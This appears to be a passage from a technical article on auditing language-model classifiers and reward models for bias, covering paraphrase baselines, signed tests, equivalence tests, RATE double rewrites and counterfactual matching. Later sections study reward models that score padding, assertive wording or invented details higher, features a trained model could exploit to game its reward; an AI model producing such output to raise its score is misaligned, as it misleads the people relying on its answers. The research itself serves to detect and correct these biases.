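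Their last reanalysis used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, that Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote with the help of a language model. Each decision is repeated with the age, race and gender of the person concerned varied. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* reported that Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white over a 60-year-old white man, and disfavoured older people. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in the Llama 3.1 models. Changing "white" to "Black" raised the larger model's log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes they tested produced significantly more divergence than a matched paraphrase. They note that this doesn't contradict the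 original result, which concerned a different model.

### A consistent direction can disappear among the flips

The DiscrimEval result is less reassuring than it sounds, because all of the tests were unsigned: they compared the size of score changes and ignored their direction. Suppose changing an applicant's race lowers every score by 0.05, while paraphrasing lowers half of the scores by 0.05 and raises the other half by 0.05. Both edits move every score by the same amount, so an unsigned test shows no difference. But the change of race puts every applicant at a disadvantage, while the paraphrases leave the average score unchanged.

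Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out how easily a flip rate can hide such an effect when a model's answers are partly random. They ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 unchanged cases, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. If the probability of "yes" is p₀ before an edit and p₁ after it, repeated runs on the unchanged text disagree at a rate of f₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀), and runs on the edited text at f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁). The expected flip rate between one run on each text is

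flip rate = ½(f₀ + f₁) + (p₁ − p₀)²

The effect enters the total number of flips as a square, so small effects almost vanish. If an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 for each of 1,000 texts, we would expect 500 flips between the two versions, compared with 490 from randomness alone. No auditor would notice the extra ten. Counting the flips in each direction would reveal the effect, because 300 would go from "no" to "yes" and only 200 from "yes" to "no", an imbalance far too large to be chance.

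Whether an effect exceeds that of ordinary paraphrasing can depend on whether the differences keep their sign. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) compares how strongly ten language models prefer stereotyped sentences in different languages, with English items reworded in English as the baseline. For Korean, the signed drop in the average score clearly exceeded the baseline, but the absolute gap did not clearly exceed the absolute gap from rewording.

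Tamkin and colleagues used a signed regression on 9,450 prompts. They also had a language model rewrite the decision questions in six other styles, including a bulleted list and a sloppy version with typos. The effects varied in size but not in direction, which would be surprising if Claude 2.0 were reacting to wording at random. Yang and colleagues had the scores for a signed comparison with the Llama models but considered their regression a poor fit, because each change started from the same reference profile. It would have been simpler to subtract each paraphrase's score from the matching variant's score and test whether the average difference is zero.

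An unsigned comparison shows whether a classifier is more sensitive to the attribute than to wording in general, which helps in deciding whether the attribute deserves special attention. A signed average shows whether the classifier treats women worse than men, and it can reveal such a difference even when the classifier reacts far more strongly to wording. However, effects in opposite directions on different texts cancel out in a signed average, so it makes sense to report both.

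### How much a null result rules out

Most of the findings of no effect come from small samples. Suppose that five of 100 texts flip under the paraphrase but not under the gender swap. To pass the threshold of 0.05/12 in an exact paired test, at least 19 would have to flip under the gender swap but not under the paraphrase. The test would usually miss a gender effect that added ten flips. Yang and colleagues found a clear effect in the biographies, a sample almost 45 times as large.

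An auditor can find out what a test would miss by adding an effect of known size to the data and checking how often the test detects it. Kumar did this with reworded English items, using a score from 0 to 1 and about 360 items per language. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, a shift of 0.04 in 70% and a shift of 0.02 in 19%. Detecting a shift of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) similarly checks the size of the estimate by planting a disparity of 0.5, which it estimates as 0.48.

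To support a claim that an effect is negligible, an auditor should decide how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. This is called an equivalence test, and it is needed because even a powerful test that finds no effect doesn't prove that the effect is zero. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied it to 17 models, some in several configurations. The models assessed pain cases in which only the patient's race and sex varied, including 50 written by clinicians for a dataset called Q-Pain. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. For ratings of pain severity, every difference was also equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. In the first study, which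 covered four models, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so Young and Matthews claim only that they detected no difference.

The MedQA result can be read the same way. A rough calculation from the published p-value puts the smaller model's excess flip rate between about −2 and +3 percentage points. That range rules out gender by itself flipping one in seven more diagnoses than rewording does, but it does not rule out a smaller effect, especially one with a consistent direction.

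### No paraphrase is neutral

The baseline assumes that paraphrases leave the correct answer unchanged, but some change it. In the long paraphrase of the post about sneezing, the closing question "Should I be worried?!" became a question about whether to worry "or consider this urgent". Urgency is relevant to deciding who should visit a clinic, so the output of a model that makes this decision could reasonably change.

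Such errors make the test too strict. Suppose a classifier changes its label for 10% of faithful paraphrases and 50% of paraphrases that alter the meaning. If one paraphrase in ten alters the meaning, the measured baseline is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. An attribute edit that flipped 14% of labels would then appear to have no effect beyond that of rewording, although the true baseline is 10%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading their null results as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing", which is a weaker claim than "no effect".

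The error rate depends on the kind of paraphrase. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AUGMENT, a method for generating five kinds: changed prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. Three annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases, written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, of questions about gender. A paraphrase was valid if it followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. For GPT-4o, 92% of the formal paraphrases were valid, but only 33% of the changes of voice were. The changes of voice often failed because the model had made other changes as well. About 9% of GPT-4o's synonym paraphrases and 20% of DeepSeek's changed the meaning, although the annotators often disagreed about synonyms.

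Paraphrases that pass such checks can still affect a classifier in different ways. Chataigner and colleagues filtered paraphrases automatically and gave them to nine language models, using tests that included BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Formal wording raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 1.92% relative to the original questions, and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. The average change over all five kinds of paraphrase was only −0.12%, so an auditor who looked at the average would have thought the model was barely affected by rewording. For Gemma 3 12B, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. With unrestricted paraphrases, these changes shrank to −3.49% and +0.22%.

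Some of the largest differences may be due to chance, since the study compares many models, subsets and kinds of paraphrase. All five kinds significantly changed Gemma 3 12B's overall accuracy on BBQ, but none did so on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change, if a paraphrase corrects as many as it spoils.

A measured effect can therefore be larger than one baseline and smaller than another. If an auditor asks for a paraphrase without specifying the kind, the mix depends on the generator. In the AUGMENT study, free paraphrases were mostly formal rewordings and synonym substitutions, with few changes of preposition. A formal paraphrase is also a poor baseline for an audit of formality, because it changes the target attribute. Kumar reworded the English items by translating them into another language and back, and the choice of language affected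 the baseline. Translating through German often left the sentence unchanged and gave the smallest shift, while Japanese gave the largest.

When the edit is a single word, a placebo word may be a closer match than a paraphrase. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compares adding "White" or "Black" to a description with adding "standing" in the same position. Averaged over five models, the score shifted by 0.025 for "White", 0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing". The effect of "Black" therefore isn't explained by the addition of a word alone. Such a placebo is harder to find for an attribute like politeness, which affects the wording of a whole text.

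The choice of baseline matters most when every edit goes in the same direction, because any shift that the baseline itself causes then becomes part of the estimated effect. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, from 2019, on Q-Pain by changing patients from White to Asian. The change lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 compared with an added sentence, which was highly significant, but by only 0.004 compared with a matched paraphrase, which was not significant. For the biographies, they swapped gender in both directions, so the baseline's shift cancelled out, and the larger Qwen model's estimates were almost identical with the two baselines (−0.485 and −0.488). An auditor who can edit in only one direction should report the result for more than one baseline, or compare the variant with a double rewrite of the same text.

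## Rewriting twice to cancel the generator's side effects

To make a double rewrite, an auditor has the generator change the target attribute and then change it back. The double rewrite has the same attribute value as the original but, like the single rewrite, has passed through the generator. If the generator corrects spelling whenever it rewrites, both rewrites are correctly spelled, so spelling can't explain a difference between their scores.

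Reber and colleagues built their method, RATE, on this comparison. They credit Nikolaos Ignatiadis with the original idea of using double rewrites as a test. If a rewrite changes only a text's sentiment, changing the sentiment back should restore the original score. When they tried this on answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with AI assistants, the scores as a whole shifted, so the rewrites must have changed other things too.

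### What a single rewrite gets wrong

Let R(y) be the classifier's score for a text y, and let Re(y, w) be the text the generator returns when asked to give y the attribute value w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with its variant:

If the original has the attribute: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

If the original lacks it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

An experiment by Reber and colleagues shows the problem. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The table gives two of the reviews, with scores from FsfairX, an open reward model.

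| Original | Score of original | Score of rewrite | Score of rewritten rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Opens with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The first review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When asked for a version that opens with a consonant, GPT-4o wrote "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and also corrected the review's other typos. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives the opening vowel an apparent effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. The second rewrite restored "It was" but not the typos, and it also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The other review had no typos to correct, so both methods give an effect close to zero. Averaged over the two reviews, the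 effect is −1.0 with single rewrites and −0.05 with double rewrites.

### The procedure

RATE starts with a collection of texts, each with a label for whether it has the attribute.

1. The generator rewrites every text to the opposite attribute value.
2. The generator rewrites each result back to the original value.
3. The classifier scores both rewrites. The method doesn't use the original's score.
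4. For texts that had the attribute, the auditor averages R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)). This estimates the effect on texts that have the attribute (the ATT).
5. For texts that lacked it, the auditor averages R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)), which estimates the effect on texts without it (the ATU).
6. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the number of texts in each group, is the estimated average treatment effect.

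Reber and colleagues used a short instruction that named the new value and ended "but change *nothing* else". When a text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to answer. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them $60, at batch prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

### Why the side effects cancel

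The proof divides the properties of a text into three parts. W is the target attribute. Z stands for the off-target properties that the generator leaves alone, such as topic and language. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the off-target properties that the generator may change, such as spelling. The proof then needs two assumptions:

- **Same side effects in both directions.** After any rewrite, ξ is a random draw from one distribution, whichever way the generator changed the attribute. For example, the generator is as likely to correct typos when it makes a text negative as when it makes one positive.
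- **Additive scores.** The score is a sum, R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ). A typo therefore costs the same in a positive text as in a negative one.

The original text has the attribute, and its changeable properties have the value v, so y = Y(1, z, v). The first rewrite is Y(0, z, ξ₁) and the second is Y(1, z, ξ₂). The expected difference between the two rewrites' scores is as follows.

| Expected difference | Reason |
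|---|---|
| E[R(Y(1, z, ξ₂)) − R(Y(0, z, ξ₁))] | Definition of the double-rewrite estimate |
| = A(1, z) + E[B(ξ₂)] − A(0, z) − E[B(ξ₁)] | Scores are additive |
| = A(1, z) − A(0, z) | ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, so their expected contributions are equal |
| = [A(1, z) + B(v)] − [A(0, z) + B(v)] | Adding and subtracting B(v) changes nothing |
| = R(Y(1, z, v)) − R(Y(0, z, v)) | Scores are additive |

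The last line is the effect of the attribute in the original text, with its original spelling. The argument for texts without the attribute is the same with the signs reversed. If the scores are also bounded and the texts are an independent random sample, the estimate is unbiased and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts.

The same algebra gives the error of the single-rewrite estimate. For a text with the attribute, the expected difference is the true effect plus B(v) − E[B(ξ)], which is the original's score for spelling minus that of a typical rewrite. For a text without the attribute, the error has the opposite sign. If half the texts have the attribute and typos are equally common in both halves, the errors cancel in the overall average, although the ATT and ATU are still wrong. If typos are more common in one half, the remaining error is half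 the score difference that typos cause between the groups. This is why the two reviews in the table averaged −1.0 when the typos lowered the score by 2.0 points.

Reber and colleagues say there is no reason to expect in advance that imperfect rewrites can reveal a causal effect, and that the proof establishes only that they do under some conditions.

### Tests with known effects, and real reward models

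Whether those conditions hold in practice has to be tested experimentally. In the vowel experiment, the double-rewrite estimate, unlike the raw and single-rewrite estimates, stayed near zero however many typos Reber and colleagues added.

The experiment on length used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the sentiment classifier, and each sample had about 9,000 film reviews. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last sample, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. Single rewrites gave estimates near zero that became slightly more negative as the correlation between length and sentiment grew, while the estimates from double rewrites stayed stable.

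An opening vowel and length should have almost no effect in these tests, so a method that always returned zero would also have passed. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness, which should matter, on scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. It used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each answer for helpfulness and complexity. As Reber and colleagues made helpful answers more likely to be complex, the raw estimate rose. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant positive estimates, and the double-rewrite estimates were more stable.

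They then applied RATE to leading reward models of the time. The raw comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that "length bias", the widely reported tendency of reward models to favour long answers, may be mainly an artefact of comparing existing texts, in which long answers also differ in other ways. The Korean company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, this model improved less on length than the raw comparison suggests, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

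Reber and colleagues publish eight randomly chosen examples from ELI5, a collection of answers from an internet forum, which show how a higher score for tidier writing can be mistaken for an effect of length. One is a lower-case post that begins "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". ArmoRM gave the original 0.117, the longer rewrite 0.155 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original suggests that length adds 0.038, but about 0.03 of that gain remained after GPT-4o shortened the text again. Across the eight examples, the average effect of length is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight texts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference is in the direction that Reber and colleagues report.

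### When the errors do not cancel

Typo correction is an easy case for RATE because the first rewrite, in either direction, leaves no typos for the second to correct. Other generator habits don't work this way. Suppose a scorer gives 0.01 points per word and ignores sentiment, so the true effect of positive sentiment is zero. The table shows how two generator habits affect 100-word originals.

| Generator's habit | Original | Words in original, first and second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
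|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds ten words only when making a text positive | Positive | 100, 100, 110 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Adds ten words only when making a text positive | Negative | 100, 110, 110 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Adds ten words in every rewrite | Positive | 100, 110, 120 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Adds ten words in every rewrite | Negative | 100, 110, 120 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

If the generator adds words only when making texts positive, and half the originals are positive, both methods produce a false effect of 0.05. The second rewrite moves the error from the negative originals to the positive ones without reducing it.

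If every rewrite adds ten words, the errors cancel in a balanced sample. With 80% positive originals, however, the double-rewrite estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. The ATT and ATU estimates are wrong whatever the balance. The assumption about side effects fails here even though the generator adds the same number of words in both directions, because the second rewrite starts from a text that is already longer.

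A second rewrite can also overshoot the original's attribute value. In one published HH-RLHF example, an answer calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, although it is labeled "not positive". GPT-4o first changed this to "a wonderful example" and then, when asked to reverse the sentiment, to "a disappointing example". The three versions scored 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051, so the single-rewrite effect is 0.002 and the double-rewrite effect is 0.052. The double-rewrite effect is larger because it compares strong praise with criticism, a bigger change than was needed to make the original positive.

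The method can also fail when the scores are not additive. Suppose a scorer adds 1 point for positive sentiment in clean text but only 0.2 in text with typos, and 60% of the originals have typos. The average effect in the originals is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Neither rewrite has typos, so RATE returns 1.0. That is the correct effect for machine-polished text, and it may be relevant for a reward model, which mostly scores text written by language models. It would be misleading for a classifier that handles customer complaints. In that case the auditor could use a program to add the same typos to both rewrites before scoring them.

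To look for such failures, the auditor can run the checks for off-target changes on the first and second rewrites instead of on the originals and variants. If the positive versions are consistently longer than the negative ones, the instruction needs a limit on length. Reber and colleagues also suggest resampling the texts so that the attribute becomes correlated with some off-target property, then seeing whether the estimate changes. This would reveal typo corrections that fail to cancel, but not the ten words that a generator adds only to positive versions, because those appear however the auditor draws the sample.

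### One rewrite to each attribute value

An auditor can also have the generator rewrite the same original twice, once to each attribute value, and calculate

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Under the two assumptions, this estimate has the same expected value as the double-rewrite estimate, and each text is rewritten only once. If the generator adds ten words in every rewrite, both versions of a 100-word text have 110 words and the false effect disappears. But if it adds words only when making a text positive, the false effect is 0.1 for every original, twice the average error of the double rewrite.

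Another difficulty is that one of the two requests is for a value the text already has. If asked to make a positive review positive, the generator may return it unchanged, typos included, but fix the typos when it writes the negative version. The auditor is then comparing an original with a single rewrite, which brings back the bias that RATE was designed to remove. The generator may also exaggerate the attribute, for example by making a long answer even longer. Auditors using this method should check how often the generator returns the text unchanged and whether it strengthens the attribute.

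Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use one rewrite for each attribute value. They ask for minimal edits that keep the length and content about the same, and they avoid attributes that would require major changes. In their final tests, they use three rewriting models from different providers (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). A bias that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's habits, though it could still come from a habit they share.

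### Double rewrites and paraphrase baselines

A double rewrite removes the generator's side effects from the average shift in score. A paraphrase baseline like the one Yang and colleagues used shows whether the classifier reacts more strongly to the attribute than to rewording in general. An auditor checking whether the classifier treats polite and blunt customers unequally needs the corrected average from the double rewrite, even if paraphrases change the scores much more.

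If a program makes the edit, for example by replacing one name with another, there are no generator side effects to cancel, and a baseline is enough. The same is often true of formatting edits. To compare formatted and plain answers, *SteerRM* had a language model write 500 answers and then remove only the formatting marks, and a program checked that none remained. If a language model has to rewrite the text more freely, the auditor should use double rewrites to estimate the average effect, and add a baseline before claiming that the classifier is unusually sensitive to the attribute.

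An auditor can use both a double rewrite and a paraphrase by starting from the first rewrite. The generator makes two new versions of it, one that changes the attribute back and one that paraphrases to a similar extent but leaves the attribute unchanged. Both versions have then passed through the generator twice, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a double rewrite with a paraphrase of the original.

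### Small effects can change many rankings

The finding that length bias may be mostly an artefact seems to conflict with the results of *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), where many reward models do poorly on Hard pairs, in which the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. The benchmark has three versions of each correct and each incorrect answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and it also removed the formatting and summarized the answers to make the other versions. Comparing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per question: three Hard, three Easy (the correct answer has the more elaborate style) and three Normal (the styles match).

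| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| NCSOFT's model | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The NCSOFT model is 6.9 points more accurate than FsfairX on the Hard pairs, but its accuracy is still 22 points lower on the Hard pairs than on the Normal pairs, which fits RATE's finding that the correction was incomplete.

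One of the paper's examples helps explain how a small effect on scores can cause so many errors. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement". Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, which more than offset the 0.01 drop from the error. An average effect of 0.19 could look negligible beside the usual spread of scores and still reverse the ranking of many pairs in which the correct answer scores only slightly higher.

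The two methods also change different things. RATE's instruction is to make the text longer and change nothing else. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the correct detailed answers average 351 tokens and the concise ones 40, so the longer version contains much more information. A reward model could reasonably score the longer version higher for that, although extra detail shouldn't outweigh a factual error.

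Recent reward models still have trouble with the Hard pairs. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five and found accuracies between 44.6% and 60.0%. Its correction, which edits the last layer of a reward model, raised the average from 52.5% to 60.8%. The method uses controlled rewrites to learn how the model represents an attribute such as length, and it includes a separate term for changes that all the rewrites share. This term models the side effects of rewriting, which RATE instead cancels.

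A simpler correction can replace one bias with another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports results for a correction that estimates the part of the score due to length and subtracts it. The correction raised FsfairX's accuracy on the Hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1%, but lowered it on the Easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 71%. An auditor who tested only the Hard pairs would have missed the drop on the Easy pairs and concluded that the correction had removed the bias. The paper's starting figures for FsfairX are somewhat higher than those in the original benchmark.

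To measure how reward models react to length, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B expand its own correct maths answers from about 171 words to 477. They then compared both versions with an incorrect answer. They rewrote each answer only once, but the same model had written the originals, so there was probably less to tidy up than in forum posts.

### Checking the reaction against human preferences

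*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to test four reward models and three language models prompted as judges. GPT-4o rewrote answers to be longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, then rewrote them again to reverse the change. The test used 100 questions for each attribute, and three people also chose between the two versions of each answer.

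Across the five attributes, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people often did too, and the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of those cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The prompted judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Comparing the models' choices with people's helps distinguish strong preferences that people share from those that are probably errors.

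These percentages show only how often each version won, so a small side effect can change them a lot. If two versions would otherwise tie and one is always slightly longer, a scorer that favours length will choose the longer one every time. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example for jargon, the plain sentence has 9 words and the technical one has 15. If that is typical, rewriting twice cannot cancel the length difference, because it always favours the technical version.

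The training data partly explained the preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the four reward models, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

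### Finding biases that nobody listed

The audits so far start from a list of suspected biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead show a language model sampled answers with their scores and have it propose attributes that the reward model might favour. They measure each attribute's effect with rewrites, keep the most promising attributes and have the language model propose variations of them. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average score but Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judge, prefers the version without it.

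Some attributes will look effective by chance in a search like this, so Wang and colleagues tested the 17 that survived on questions the search had not used. Ten were significant for both the judge and the reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Surprisingly, the reward model often scored answers higher when they had three spaces between words. It also scored answers an average of 2.52 points higher when they included invented details about fictitious events, while the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

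*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, trains a language model to propose the explanations. This "explainer" sees two answers to the same question, knows which one the reward model scored higher, and names features that might account for the difference, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A second language model then tests each proposal in two ways:

- **ADD:** it puts the feature into the lower-scored answer, whose score should rise.
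- **REMOVE:** it takes the feature out of the higher-scored answer, whose score should fall.

The explainer first learns from proposals written by GPT-4o. It then proposes features for new pairs, and further training makes it more likely to produce proposals that pass both tests than ones that don't. The table shows the share of proposals that passed for FsfairX when the explainer was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It made three proposals for each of 300 new pairs.

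| Source of the proposals | ADD | REMOVE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before training on test results | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The tests compare each edited answer with its original, as in a single-rewrite audit. Requiring proposals to pass both the ADD and REMOVE tests still gives some protection against the generator's side effects. If its polishing raised every score, all the ADD tests would pass but all the REMOVE tests would fail. Random changes are harder to rule out, because if edits were equally likely to raise or lower scores whatever the feature, a quarter of testable proposals would pass both tests by chance. The trained explainer does much better than that, but a paraphrase baseline would show how many of its successes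 any edit could have produced.

One published example shows how an ADD test can mislead. The proposed feature was an invitation for the user to say which type of wave they meant. The lower-scored answer ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, which the generator replaced with the invitation. The score rose by about 2.5 points, but removing the same kind of invitation from the higher-scored answer lowered its score by only 0.3. Much of the rise may therefore have come from deleting the irrelevant question.

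To limit such changes, a language model first marks the passages that show the feature, and the generator edits around them. On 50 pairs, GPT-4.1 mini rated the REMOVE edits 9.19 out of 10 with this guidance and 8.43 without it. The difference was negligible for ADD edits (9.49 with guidance and 9.44 without).

RewardExplainer used 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six features that could raise scores without improving an answer. They include padding, repeating the user's details, and more assertive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". The reward models were then trained on pairs with such features added to the worse answer. The next table compares their accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial features, with their accuracy after training on an equal amount of ordinary data.

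| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data produced more than half the gain for each model, and targeted data added only 0.4 points for the Skywork model. The advantage of targeted data was larger on a second test of bias, JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX reached 70.4% with targeted data and 65.1% with ordinary data. On JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, targeted training raised FsfairX's accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered RM-Mistral-7B's by 1.3 points and the Skywork model's by 0.4.

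## Whether an edited text matches what a real change would have produced

A variant can pass all the earlier checks and still differ from what the writer would have written if the attribute had been different. Suppose a diner writes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." If the waiter had been friendly, the diner might have changed only the comment about the waiter, or might have stayed for dessert and described that as well. Nobody can observe the review the diner would have written, so an auditor can't compare a variant with it.

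Researchers have tried two substitutes for the text a real change would have produced. One is a version written by people. The other is the output of an artificial text-generating process, rerun with one thing changed. The two lead to opposite conclusions about how well language models write variants.

### Reference texts written by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a dataset of restaurant reviews, by having crowd workers edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. The workers made each review's opinion of the food, service, ambience or noise positive or negative, or removed it, and kept everything else the same. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the opinions in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended opinion.

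These pairs can themselves serve as an audit. When workers changed the opinion of the food from negative to positive, people's overall rating rose by 1.84 stars on average, and BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.90. For service, the rise was 0.98 stars for people and 1.42 for BERT, so BERT seems to give service too much weight.

The main purpose of CEBaB, however, is to test other ways of estimating such effects. If f(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the five ratings, the reference effect for a review x is

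f(x edited by a person) − f(x)

A method under test estimates this effect without seeing the human edit. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the effect measured from the human edit, both of which are lists of numbers. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, which compare the direction of the effects, their size, or both. Most of the methods they tested examined a classifier's internal workings or fitted a simpler model to its predictions. Almost none beat a simple baseline that finds another review with the desired opinions and compares its score with the original's.

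### Matching instead of rewriting

That baseline is a form of matching, which replaces rewriting with a search. To estimate the effect of good service, an auditor takes a review that criticises the service and looks for similar reviews that praise it. "Similar" can mean that the opinions of food, ambience and noise agree, or that the embeddings of the two texts have a high cosine similarity. If m₁(x) to m_K(x) are the K closest matches, the estimated effect is

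(1/K) Σ f(mᵢ(x)) − f(x)

Searching a collection for matching texts avoids unintended edits such as corrected typos or added greetings, because no generator rewrites the texts. It is also up to 1,000 times faster than generating. But the auditor needs labels for the target attribute and a collection that contains good matches, and confounding remains a risk.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues compared matching with rewriting on CEBaB. They asked ChatGPT to change one opinion in a review while keeping the others fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on pairs of original reviews and human edits. They tested 24 kinds of change on five sentiment classifiers: three small models trained on restaurant reviews and two Llama 2 chat models. The table gives the average error when each estimate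 used one variant or match and when it used ten.

| Method | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with a specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted opinions | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

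Rewriting did far better than matching. The best matching method used an encoder that Gat and colleagues had trained to place a review close to ChatGPT's edits of the right opinion, further from other reviews with suitable opinions, and furthest from edits of the wrong opinion. When they added the human edits to the pool of candidates, the method's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The encoder could evidently identify a good match, but the original pool of about 730 reviews rarely contained one as close as the human edits.

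Averaging over more matches reduces the error only up to a point, because each additional match is less similar to the original. For one classifier, DistilBERT, the error was lowest with about 20 matches and was as high with 100 as with one.

### The argument that explanations need counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues also argue that no method can explain a classifier faithfully unless it approximates counterfactuals. They start from a modest requirement called order-faithfulness. If a method gives one change a higher score than another, such as better food over better service, the first change must really have the larger effect on the classifier:

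E[S(A)] > E[S(B)] exactly when effect(A) > effect(B)

Here S is the method's score, averaged over samples of texts, and A and B are the two changes. The estimates don't have to be accurate as long as their order is right.

The first half of the proof concerns methods that use approximate counterfactuals. It assumes that the classifier's output for an approximate text equals its output for the true counterfactual plus an error ε, and that ε averages zero. The errors then cancel out and the average equals the true effect, so the order of the estimated effects must be right.

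The other half concerns methods that use only existing texts, the classifier's outputs and the attribute labels. Suppose such a method correctly ranks A's effect above B's. Gat and colleagues construct a second world with a hidden confounding factor and a different classifier, where B has the larger effect but all the data available to the method look the same. The method must therefore return the same ranking, which is wrong in the second world.

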